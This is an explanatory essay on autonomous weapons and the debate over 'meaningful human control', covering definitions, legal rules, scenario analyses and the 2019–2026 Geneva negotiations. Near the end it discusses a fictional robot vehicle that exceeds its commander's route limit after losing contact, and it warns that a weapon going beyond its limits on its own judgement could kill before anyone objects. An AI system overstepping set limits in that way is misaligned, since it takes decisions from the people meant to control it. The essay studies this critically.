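# Meaningful human control over weapons systems, and whether constrained human choice can answer concerns about dignity

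## Autonomous weapons and the human decision to use force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since the early 2010s, governments, armed forces, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much control people must keep over such weapons. Many of them want a standard called meaningful human control but disagree about how much control would meet it. The legal debate concerns whether a commander who uses an autonomous weapon can obey the law of war. Some people also hold that it is morally wrong for a machine process to determine who dies, even when every strike is lawful.

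### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile might describe the radar signature of one class of warship or, far more loosely, anything warm that moves. Because the profile is general, the person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular object or person it strikes, and probably will not know beforehand when or where it will strike. Each application of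 force to a particular target is an engagement.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, since its pressure plate serves as the sensor and a certain weight as the target profile. So do the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, armed forces today use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present, and nearly always under the watch of an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to restrict them and later to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

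The Israeli Harpy, a drone that attacks radar emitters, dates from the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also describes newer weapons that can attack a wider range of targets, including the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. It can reportedly complete an attack with no link to an operator. Outsiders often cannot confirm such reports. After a 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

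International forums have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service, but the disagreement is narrower than this suggests. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, defines them almost exactly as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does, although the ICRC wants a treaty restricting these weapons and the United States has resisted one. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, so its wording may change.

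Remotely piloted drones and semi-autonomous weapons are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. A drone's pilot may sit a thousand kilometres away but still looks at the target, chooses it and fires, even though software can do much of the flying. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, drones could adjust their course and home in after losing the radio signal, but operators still picked the final groups of targets by hand. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

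The other is the decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. Because a person makes that decision, the system is not an autonomous weapon, even though it may be far more sophisticated than a mine and may influence an attack more than any autopilot does. The ICRC nonetheless lists decision-support systems beside autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI that pose significant risks.

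### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers often classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. A weapon with a human in the loop requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks by itself unless a person stops it. A weapon with a human out of the loop attacks without any human involvement after activation. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval, and the Department of Defense includes such "operator-supervised" systems in its definition of autonomous weapons.

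A weapon can change category without a change of hardware. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which, according to Just Security, puts a human in the loop. An armed force that found waiting for the operator's decision too slow could presumably drop that step.

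Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that the US directive on autonomous weapons does not contain. The directive requires that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the level varies with the weapon and the setting. Targeting doctrine is also changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the US military approved principles in April 2026 that envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

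The loop vocabulary is seriously limited because it describes whether a person has a say but not how good that say is. An operator who studies a target for an hour and one who presses a button after two seconds are both "in the loop". A supervisor can be described as "on the loop" even if they cannot react before the weapon fires.

### The rules of attack

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how armed conflict is fought, contains three main rules on attacks.

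- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A commander may strike a tank, but not a truck carrying fleeing civilians.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one parked tank would hardly justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it.
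- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. If a school bus pulls up next to the tank, the strike has to wait.

All three depend on circumstances, which change fast in war. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it serves the army. A soldier who has laid down his weapon and is raising his hands must not be attacked, though his movements may look to a sensor much like those of a man about to aim a rifle. For this reason the ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, from objects that become military through their use, location or purpose. It would limit autonomous weapons to targets in the first group and prohibit those that target people directly.

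In the ICRC's view, the law binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and they cannot delegate the judgements it requires to a machine. Because an autonomous weapon can strike without further human intervention once activated, whoever activates it must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is a demanding reading from an organisation that is campaigning for new rules, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ even on when an "attack" begins.

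International human rights law protects individuals against states in peacetime and, to a disputed extent, in war. Its central rule here is that no one may be arbitrarily deprived of life. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that police may therefore use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The law of war is much more permissive. On the usual reading, it allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, whereas a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would be committing a crime. Human Rights Watch accepts that in armed conflict the rules of distinction and proportionality can determine which killings are arbitrary, so on the battlefield the right to life may add little to the three rules above. Human rights law also requires states to prosecute grave violations and repair the harm. The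 dignity argument against autonomous weapons starts from the principle underlying all of human rights law, that every person has inherent worth.

### The forum in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose protocols deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. A Group of Governmental Experts, in practice a meeting of state delegations, negotiates text on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block what all the others want. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave the group two more years but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call at the United Nations to negotiate an instrument.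 Campaigners blame the consensus procedure, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" it against progress. There is an argument for the rule, since a treaty that the major military powers refused to join would not bind many of the likeliest users of these weapons.

### Two scenarios

Most of the hard questions about human control come up in two simple cases.

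**The loitering drone.** A commander sends a drone over an area of 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes, to attack whatever matches the profile of an armoured vehicle. She decides whether to launch, where, for how long and against what profile. She does not decide which vehicle the drone will hit, and in the plain version of the case she cannot call it off. (If she could watch and abort, she would be on the loop.)

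A square of that area is a little over three kilometres on a side. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses it in about five minutes, so her knowledge of the area becomes outdated while the drone is still searching. Whatever is inside at the twenty-fifth minute may have been well outside when she launched the drone.

By the American definition this is an autonomous weapon, because "armoured vehicle" is a general class and not a specific target group. It would be classified differently if she had selected one particular formation of tanks, though perhaps not for long. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

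Whether the commander can lawfully launch the drone depends heavily on where it will operate. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers are military by nature, which supports the case that the launch is lawful. But the ICRC regards activating an autonomous weapon against targets such as troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The same drone with the same settings might therefore be lawful over empty desert and unlawful at the edge of a town. In either place, the vehicles are likely to have crews, so although the target profile describes an object, a strike is likely to kill people about whom the commander has made no individual decision.

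**The approving officer.** Software sifts surveillance data and recommends targets, one after another, to an officer who approves or rejects each one. If he approves, a crew carries out the strike with an ordinary weapon. This case involves no autonomous weapon, and a human is in the loop for every attack.

How much the officer's approval means depends on the conditions in which he gives it. He may have an hour for each target or a few seconds. He may see the underlying images or only a name and a score, and his superiors may welcome a rejection or demand an explanation for it. A constrained choice is one that could still go either way, but that limited time or information, the volume of cases, orders or a machine's recommendation have narrowed. The commander can deliberate at length but does not decide on any particular vehicle, while the officer decides on every target but may have almost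 no time to do so.

### Three reasons for human control

The ICRC, in its summary of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, treats legal compliance and the dignity of those attacked as separate concerns, and Human Rights Watch adds the worry that nobody would answer for unlawful deaths. That makes three reasons for wanting a human in control:

1. **Lawful attacks.** The rules of attack call for judgements of context that a general target profile cannot be relied on to make.
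2. **Responsibility.** If an attack goes wrong, victims and courts need a person who understood the weapon and chose to use it, and whom they can fairly hold to account.
3. **Dignity.** Even a lawful killing with a clear author may wrong the person killed if no human being made the decision to kill that person.

A standard that serves all three reasons for human control has to be demanding. The approving officer with ten seconds per target cannot verify the software's output, and it may be unfair to blame him for its mistakes, so his approval does little for the first two. But he could still have refused, and the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argued in 2025 that this possibility of refusal is what dignity requires. If they are right, even his weak form of choice might answer the concern about dignity, though it plainly fails a standard meant to serve all three.

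## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate over autonomous weapons in April 2013 with Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a short paper on British policy. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it ruled out very little, since a human sets some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence had also written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system could apply the law of war. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what kind of control it was promising.

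The phrase "meaningful human control" is slightly older than Article 36's proposal to make it a rule of international law. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) cites an article on robotic warfare from 2001–2002 that already used the phrase. Most later definitions either build on Article 36's version or react against it.

### Control over individual attacks

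Article 36 asked that every individual attack be under meaningful human control and named three minimum conditions. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a specific object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

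Article 36 called for control over individual attacks. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, also calls for control over individual attacks and not just over operations as a whole. Others used the phrase "meaningful human control" more loosely. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that it could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. Having one of these kinds of control does not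 guarantee the others. For example, a navy may have excellent control over a missile, in that it starts, stops and flies where it should, even though nobody has considered the particular ship it sinks.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, written for a meeting in Geneva in November 2013, describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, but a simple switch could do the same job. The example has stayed in the literature, and almost everyone in the debate agrees that this person does not have meaningful control.

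They disagree about weapons that armies already own. The same memorandum discusses sensor-fused munitions such as the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell. A commander picks an area, and the munition searches it for objects that match set parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first one it finds. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Article 36 did not condemn such weapons outright. It reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and cancel the attack if necessary. It was more worried that, as sensors improve, armed forces will be tempted to claim that they can let a weapon operate on its own over a wider area and for longer.

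### What the person must know and be able to do

The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, tried to fill in the idea for delegates in Geneva. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, began with human control over any technology and found four key elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The system behaves as expected within known parameters, degrades gracefully when it breaks, and lets its user find out why it did what it did.
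- **Accurate information for the user.** The user understands the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate.
- **Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.** A person starts the process while the information behind that decision is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene afterwards.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

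"Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology. Since no human can act in picoseconds, Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene. An automatic cut-off might therefore satisfy the third element even if no person operates it, which is surprising in a definition of human control.

Roff and Moyes are much stricter about where control must sit in the chain of command. Weapons designers, trainers and courts contribute to it before and after a war, but approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it. The law of war places duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack, at the tactical level. An autonomous weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

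Roff and Moyes's requirement of human control depends on what counts as an attack, and they concede that nobody has settled how far apart in space and time two strikes can be and still belong to the same one. An army could try to describe a week of hunting for targets across a province as a single attack. Roff and Moyes see this danger and offer it as a reason to adopt their requirement, which they say would stop the meaning of "attack" from expanding. But the requirement is itself about attacks, so it can hardly do this unless somebody also fixes the limits of an attack.

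Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from existing weapons instead. They thought that states would never accept a definition that ruled out weapons now in use without controversy, some of which make civilian casualties less likely. Soldiers who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these to be under meaningful control, and drew out three components that they share:

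1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre's main opponent was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that had proposed a considerably stricter standard in 2014. It required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and have a means of aborting the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone.

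This is a good reply to the demand for full awareness, but it seems weaker as a reply to the demand for an abort switch. A thrown stone lands within seconds, more or less where the thrower was looking, so the situation has little time to change. A weapon that searches for half an hour leaves a long gap between the last human decision and the strike, which has few precedents in the history of projectiles. Horowitz and Scharre list time constraints among the measures that keep a weapon controllable, but they don't suggest a limit.

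### Limits on the weapon and its use

The ICRC relies more on restricting the weapon, so that the commander can foresee what it will do, than on describing what she must have in mind. In May 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest with limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example by permitting use only where no civilians are present. It would also require that people be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it.

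The limits on duration and area work together, but rough arithmetic for the loitering drone suggests that duration matters more. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle can cover 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, so any vehicle within 20 kilometres of the search area might enter it before the drone has finished. To know at launch what the drone could meet, the commander would need to know about traffic across some 1,500 square kilometres, which is 150 times the area she is searching. Cutting the search to five minutes reduces this to under 90 square kilometres, whereas doubling the search area for a 30-minute search adds less than a tenth. Real vehicles mostly keep to roads, so these figures overstate her difficulty, but even half an hour is a long time for one decision to cover.

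### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if the mechanism behind their action responds to reasons and is their own. They adapt this theory into two conditions for autonomous systems.

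The tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. If there is good reason to spare a vehicle because its crew is surrendering, a system under control will spare it. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

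Neither condition requires a person to approve a target or abort a strike. The person with the fire button fails the tracking condition because the weapon fires when the light comes on, whatever reasons there are against it. An autonomous weapon could in principle pass if it held its fire whenever the people behind it had reason to want that. Judging control by responsiveness to reasons has the advantage of explaining why a human presence can be worthless, but it also makes the account difficult to use. An inspector can check whether a drone has an abort switch, but would struggle to check whether it responds to every morally relevant reason that might arise in a battle.

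### Levels of supervision and the roles of the human

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a founder of ICRAC, distinguishes five levels of human supervision, which divide up the loop vocabulary more finely:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
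4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 all put a human in the loop. The approving officer from the earlier scenario is at level 3, and the loitering drone, which the commander cannot recall, is at level 5.

The scale does not settle which level is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who adopt it with small changes to levels 4 and 5, try to work this out from the purposes of control. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the human is someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the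 law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a decision over someone's life comes from a moral agent. (Whether the dignity of the person under attack really demands this is a separate argument.)

They doubt that any single level of control fits every weapon, so they propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission and its targets, the place, and how the system works. The "then" part gives the level of control. By default, people must exercise level 1 or 2, and states have to agree internationally on any exception that allows a lower level for particular weapons and uses.

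Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners have chosen in advance, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough for targets of opportunity in a structured setting, if a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as the American Phalanx gun and the Israeli Iron Dome do against incoming missiles or rockets. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon harder to predict, and each is a strong reason to require more human control.

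This is the most usable of the definitions, because a government can use it to decide what to do with a given weapon. But exceptions that depend on international consensus would be hard to obtain. Rival powers would each have a say in whether the other's ships may defend themselves at level 4, and they might well withhold agreement for reasons unrelated to human control.

### The loitering drone under each definition

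None of these authors judged the loitering drone described earlier, which operates over 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes and cannot be recalled, but their criteria point to fairly clear verdicts. The table assumes that the drone works as designed, that the commander understands it, and that in the desert case she has good intelligence that no civilians are within its reach.

| Definition | Empty desert | Edge of a town | What decides it |
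|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful | Fails | Whether her information stays adequate for 30 minutes |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails unless something else can intervene | Fails | The potential for timely intervention |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Probably fails | Whether she knows enough to ensure that any strike is lawful |
| ICRC | Fails | Fails | Nobody can supervise or deactivate the drone |
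| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Doubtful | Fails | Whether the drone responds to reasons to hold fire |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails | It operates at level 5 |

The town is the easy case, because civilian vehicles will come and go during the search. The definitions differ on the desert. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether she can make an informed decision that a strike will be lawful, and in the desert she probably can. It is less certain that the tracking condition is met, because a crew might climb out and surrender, and a drone that recognises only the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle would strike anyway.

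Adding a video link and an abort switch to the drone would remove the main objection of the ICRC and of Roff and Moyes. It would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who accept supervision with a veto for shooting down missiles but not for hunting vehicles with people inside. They would want an operator to choose the target, and the drone would then no longer be an autonomous weapon.

Suppose instead that engineers leave out the switch and give the drone much better software, which can recognise a surrender. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, human control has increased, because the drone responds to more of the reasons that matter. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the change may well make things worse, since software that has learned its behaviour is harder to predict and explain.

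In a third case, the drone carries several munitions, destroys one vehicle and, 20 minutes later, finds another three kilometres away. Roff and Moyes would have to decide whether this is a new attack, which would need a new order. Horowitz and Scharre would ask only whether the commander had enough information at launch to ensure that the second strike would also be lawful.

### Why the verdicts differ

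Much of the disagreement concerns when a person has to exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre think control at the moment of launch is enough. The philosopher Susanne Burri defends a similar view, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss. She argues that a conscientious officer will deploy an autonomous weapon only where the officer can identify conditions sufficient to make the killing permissible, and that an officer who deploys it anywhere else is responsible for the harm.

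Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the officer often cannot know whether those conditions hold. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order of hers would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. To claim this kind of control, she must be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. Her confidence should fall as the search gets longer and the setting more chaotic. They mention the Israeli Harpy NG, which can loiter for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. During that time, an enemy may move a mobile radar from an empty field to the grounds of a school. If the Harpy then strikes, the commander can plausibly say that she could not have foreseen it, and it becomes harder to hold her responsible.

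Which side is right depends on the case. Burri's officer can know what she needs to know if the weapon operates over a well-surveyed stretch of desert for five minutes, but almost certainly not if it operates over a contested region for nine hours. A definition based only on the moment of launch therefore also needs a limit on duration, as the ICRC recognises.

The definitions also differ over what a person must control. The half-hour search is one mission and, on most readings, one attack, but it includes no human decision about any particular target. The Dutch government has taken the broadest view, that people can exercise meaningful control by planning the mission. Article 36 takes the attack as its unit, and the upper levels of Sharkey's scale require control over each target. A narrower unit rules out more weapons, and the choice of unit probably rules out more of them than any argument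 over the meaning of "meaningful".

Finally, definitions differ on how much the person must know. ICRAC's 2014 standard required full awareness, which no commander has. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's word "adequate", which they took to mean enough information to judge whether the action is lawful. A person can have the other two kinds of control without this knowledge. The approving officer decides at the last moment and on one target at a time, so he meets any reasonable requirement for timing and unit. But if all he sees is a name and a score, he knows hardly more than the person with the fire button. This is why most of the definitions treat information as a separate requirement, and why Shany and Shereshevsky, who think his choice may still matter for dignity, use a narrower definition.

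*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports four elements that two earlier reviews found in common among the definitions: trained and well-informed operators, an effective means of intervening, a tested and predictable design, and accountability throughout the system's life. Three of these are close to common ground. The exception is the means of intervening, which matters most for the drone over the desert, because Horowitz and Scharre explicitly reject a requirement to be able to abort or redirect a weapon after launch.

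### Objections to the concept

A common complaint is that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to serve as a standard. Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to solve a problem without solving it. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook favours the requirement but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, unless someone specifies what it means in practice. He proposes a three-factor test for this purpose.

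The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" is useful. States with opposed interests can all support the phrase because it commits them to so little, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite her when they credit it with "constructive ambiguity". It also lets negotiators set aside the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask what people should be doing. But Crootof thinks existing humanitarian law should set a minimum, so that no state can use the new phrase to justify less protection than civilians have now.

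Article 36 (2016) defended itself similarly, maintaining that it had always presented the phrase as a way of structuring a debate, not as its conclusion. Roff and Moyes add that "meaningful" is only a placeholder, and that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary. This is a fair defence of the phrase as it stood in 2013, but a weaker one of a treaty that used the same words without defining them further, since two governments could both sign it and then disagree completely about the drone over the desert.

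Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, objects instead that the debate pays too much attention to one operator at the moment of attack, when in modern armed forces control is spread across a long targeting process. In a strike on a fixed target, intelligence staff identify the building, lawyers review it, planners choose the weapon and estimate the damage, and a commander approves the result. The pilot who releases the bomb may know very little of this and may never see the building. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar division of labour and conclude that each person is accountable for their own part. If this counts as human control, it makes little sense to require a drone operator to know everything.

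The objection is convincing for targets that people have chosen in advance, but much less so for the loitering drone, because no intelligence officer or lawyer has looked at the vehicle it will eventually hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch position, which they think has some value for planned targets and very little for targets of opportunity. They quote the ICRC as saying that control in this "wider loop" does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires. Many people can share in a decision without loss of control, as long as one of them makes it.

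The philosopher Linda Eggert has doubts about the concept itself. One reason for doubt is that control is a means to other things. A commander with perfect control over her weapons can use them to murder civilians, while a missile defence gun that fires with hardly any human involvement may harm no one and protect a crew of hundreds. If people want lawful attacks, clear responsibility and respect for the dead, they could ask for those things directly. The best answer is probably that rules about control make sense as rules about what people can check beforehand. An inspector can verify that the search lasts no more than five minutes and that somebody can stop it, but nobody can verify at the time of launch that an attack will turn out to be lawful. The rules should then differ according to the purpose they serve, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, and it may be a mistake to look for one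 amount of control that serves every purpose.

The newest challenge to meaningful human control comes from Hepworth and colleagues, who work on military robots. In April 2026 they proposed replacing it with "meaningful human command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. They believe the older idea assumes simple machines and an operator who micromanages them. Direct control needs a constant data link, which an enemy can jam, and it loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates, which could include machines, decide how to carry it out.

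They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message fails to get through, and it takes the detour because this serves the commander's broader purpose. She approves the decision when she hears of it.

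The story makes a reasonable case for delegation in a rescue, where a bad detour would at worst cause a delay, though that delay could be fatal for the soldier, but it is much less reassuring as a model for attacks. If a weapon went beyond its limits because it had lost contact and judged that its commander would approve, it might kill people before she could object. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they speak of the commander's "confidence" in the vehicle instead. An officer who delegates to a human subordinate hands the decision to someone who can understand the law, refuse an order and stand trial. A machine can do none of these things, so the commander would have to set limits tight enough to compensate. Those limits would presumably concern targets, area and duration, very much like those the ICRC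 already proposes under the heading of control.

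## The wording negotiated in Geneva and its standing

Diplomats working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have less freedom than analysts to define human control strictly. Any one of the 128 parties can block a text, so the wording must be acceptable to the United States, Russia and Israel as well as Austria and Brazil. The diplomats agreed on a formula in September 2026, after seven years in which the key phrase went through at least four versions, and none of those four contains the word "meaningful".

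### From "interaction" to "control"

The Group of Governmental Experts began with a set of guiding principles, which it completed in 2019. One of them, quoted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Under principle (c), "human-machine interaction", in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The appropriate amount and quality of interaction depend on the operational context and the weapon. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

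"Interaction" is a weak word, since it covers even a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* describes the dispute behind this wording. It was published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The United States objected to every reference to human control, joined most vocally by France, Russia and the United Kingdom. Principle (d) does contain the word "control", but in the phrase "command and control", the ordinary military term for who gives orders to whom.

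In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, set out these contents in a rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks.

The November 2024 version contained the strictest rule. It prohibited the use of weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. If that had become law, a lack of control would have made an attack unlawful even when everything it hit was a lawful target. The 12 May 2025 version also restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental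 Experts* (2026).

By December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) no longer included the prohibition on weapons without human control. It has a milder sentence instead: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. This wording makes control a means of obeying other rules, so a commander who could obey them with very little control would presumably have done enough.

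The December text went on to list measures by which states "should" ensure this control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance because they have limited its types of target, its duration and area, and the number of engagements it can undertake.
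- The system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it carries a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

In den Bosch also moved human control from the part of the text on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The move could suggest that he saw human control as more than a restatement of existing law. States were still arguing about this point when they adopted the final report.

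### The final week

The draft final report, circulated on 7 July 2026, kept four of the measures on human control and added a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It dropped the restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked the group to restore this restriction and to add a ban on weapons that target people, but still called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

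The group spent much of its 31 August meeting on a proposal by In den Bosch to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The record of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is an unofficial machine transcript, so single words may be wrong. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest "ongoing human control" over a weapon in operation. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom supported the change and answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use requires. Greece preferred the older wording but could accept the new one, because the rest of the clause made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

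The British argument is reasonable up to a point, since a timer or a fixed boundary does control a weapon. Roff and Moyes took a similar view, allowing an automatic process to supply the timely intervention they required. But if "human" describes only the judgement, the phrase no longer implies that anyone can act on that judgement once the weapon is running. New Zealand had a related concern. It wanted compliance to extend to the action itself, and not to end when somebody has determined that an attack will be lawful.

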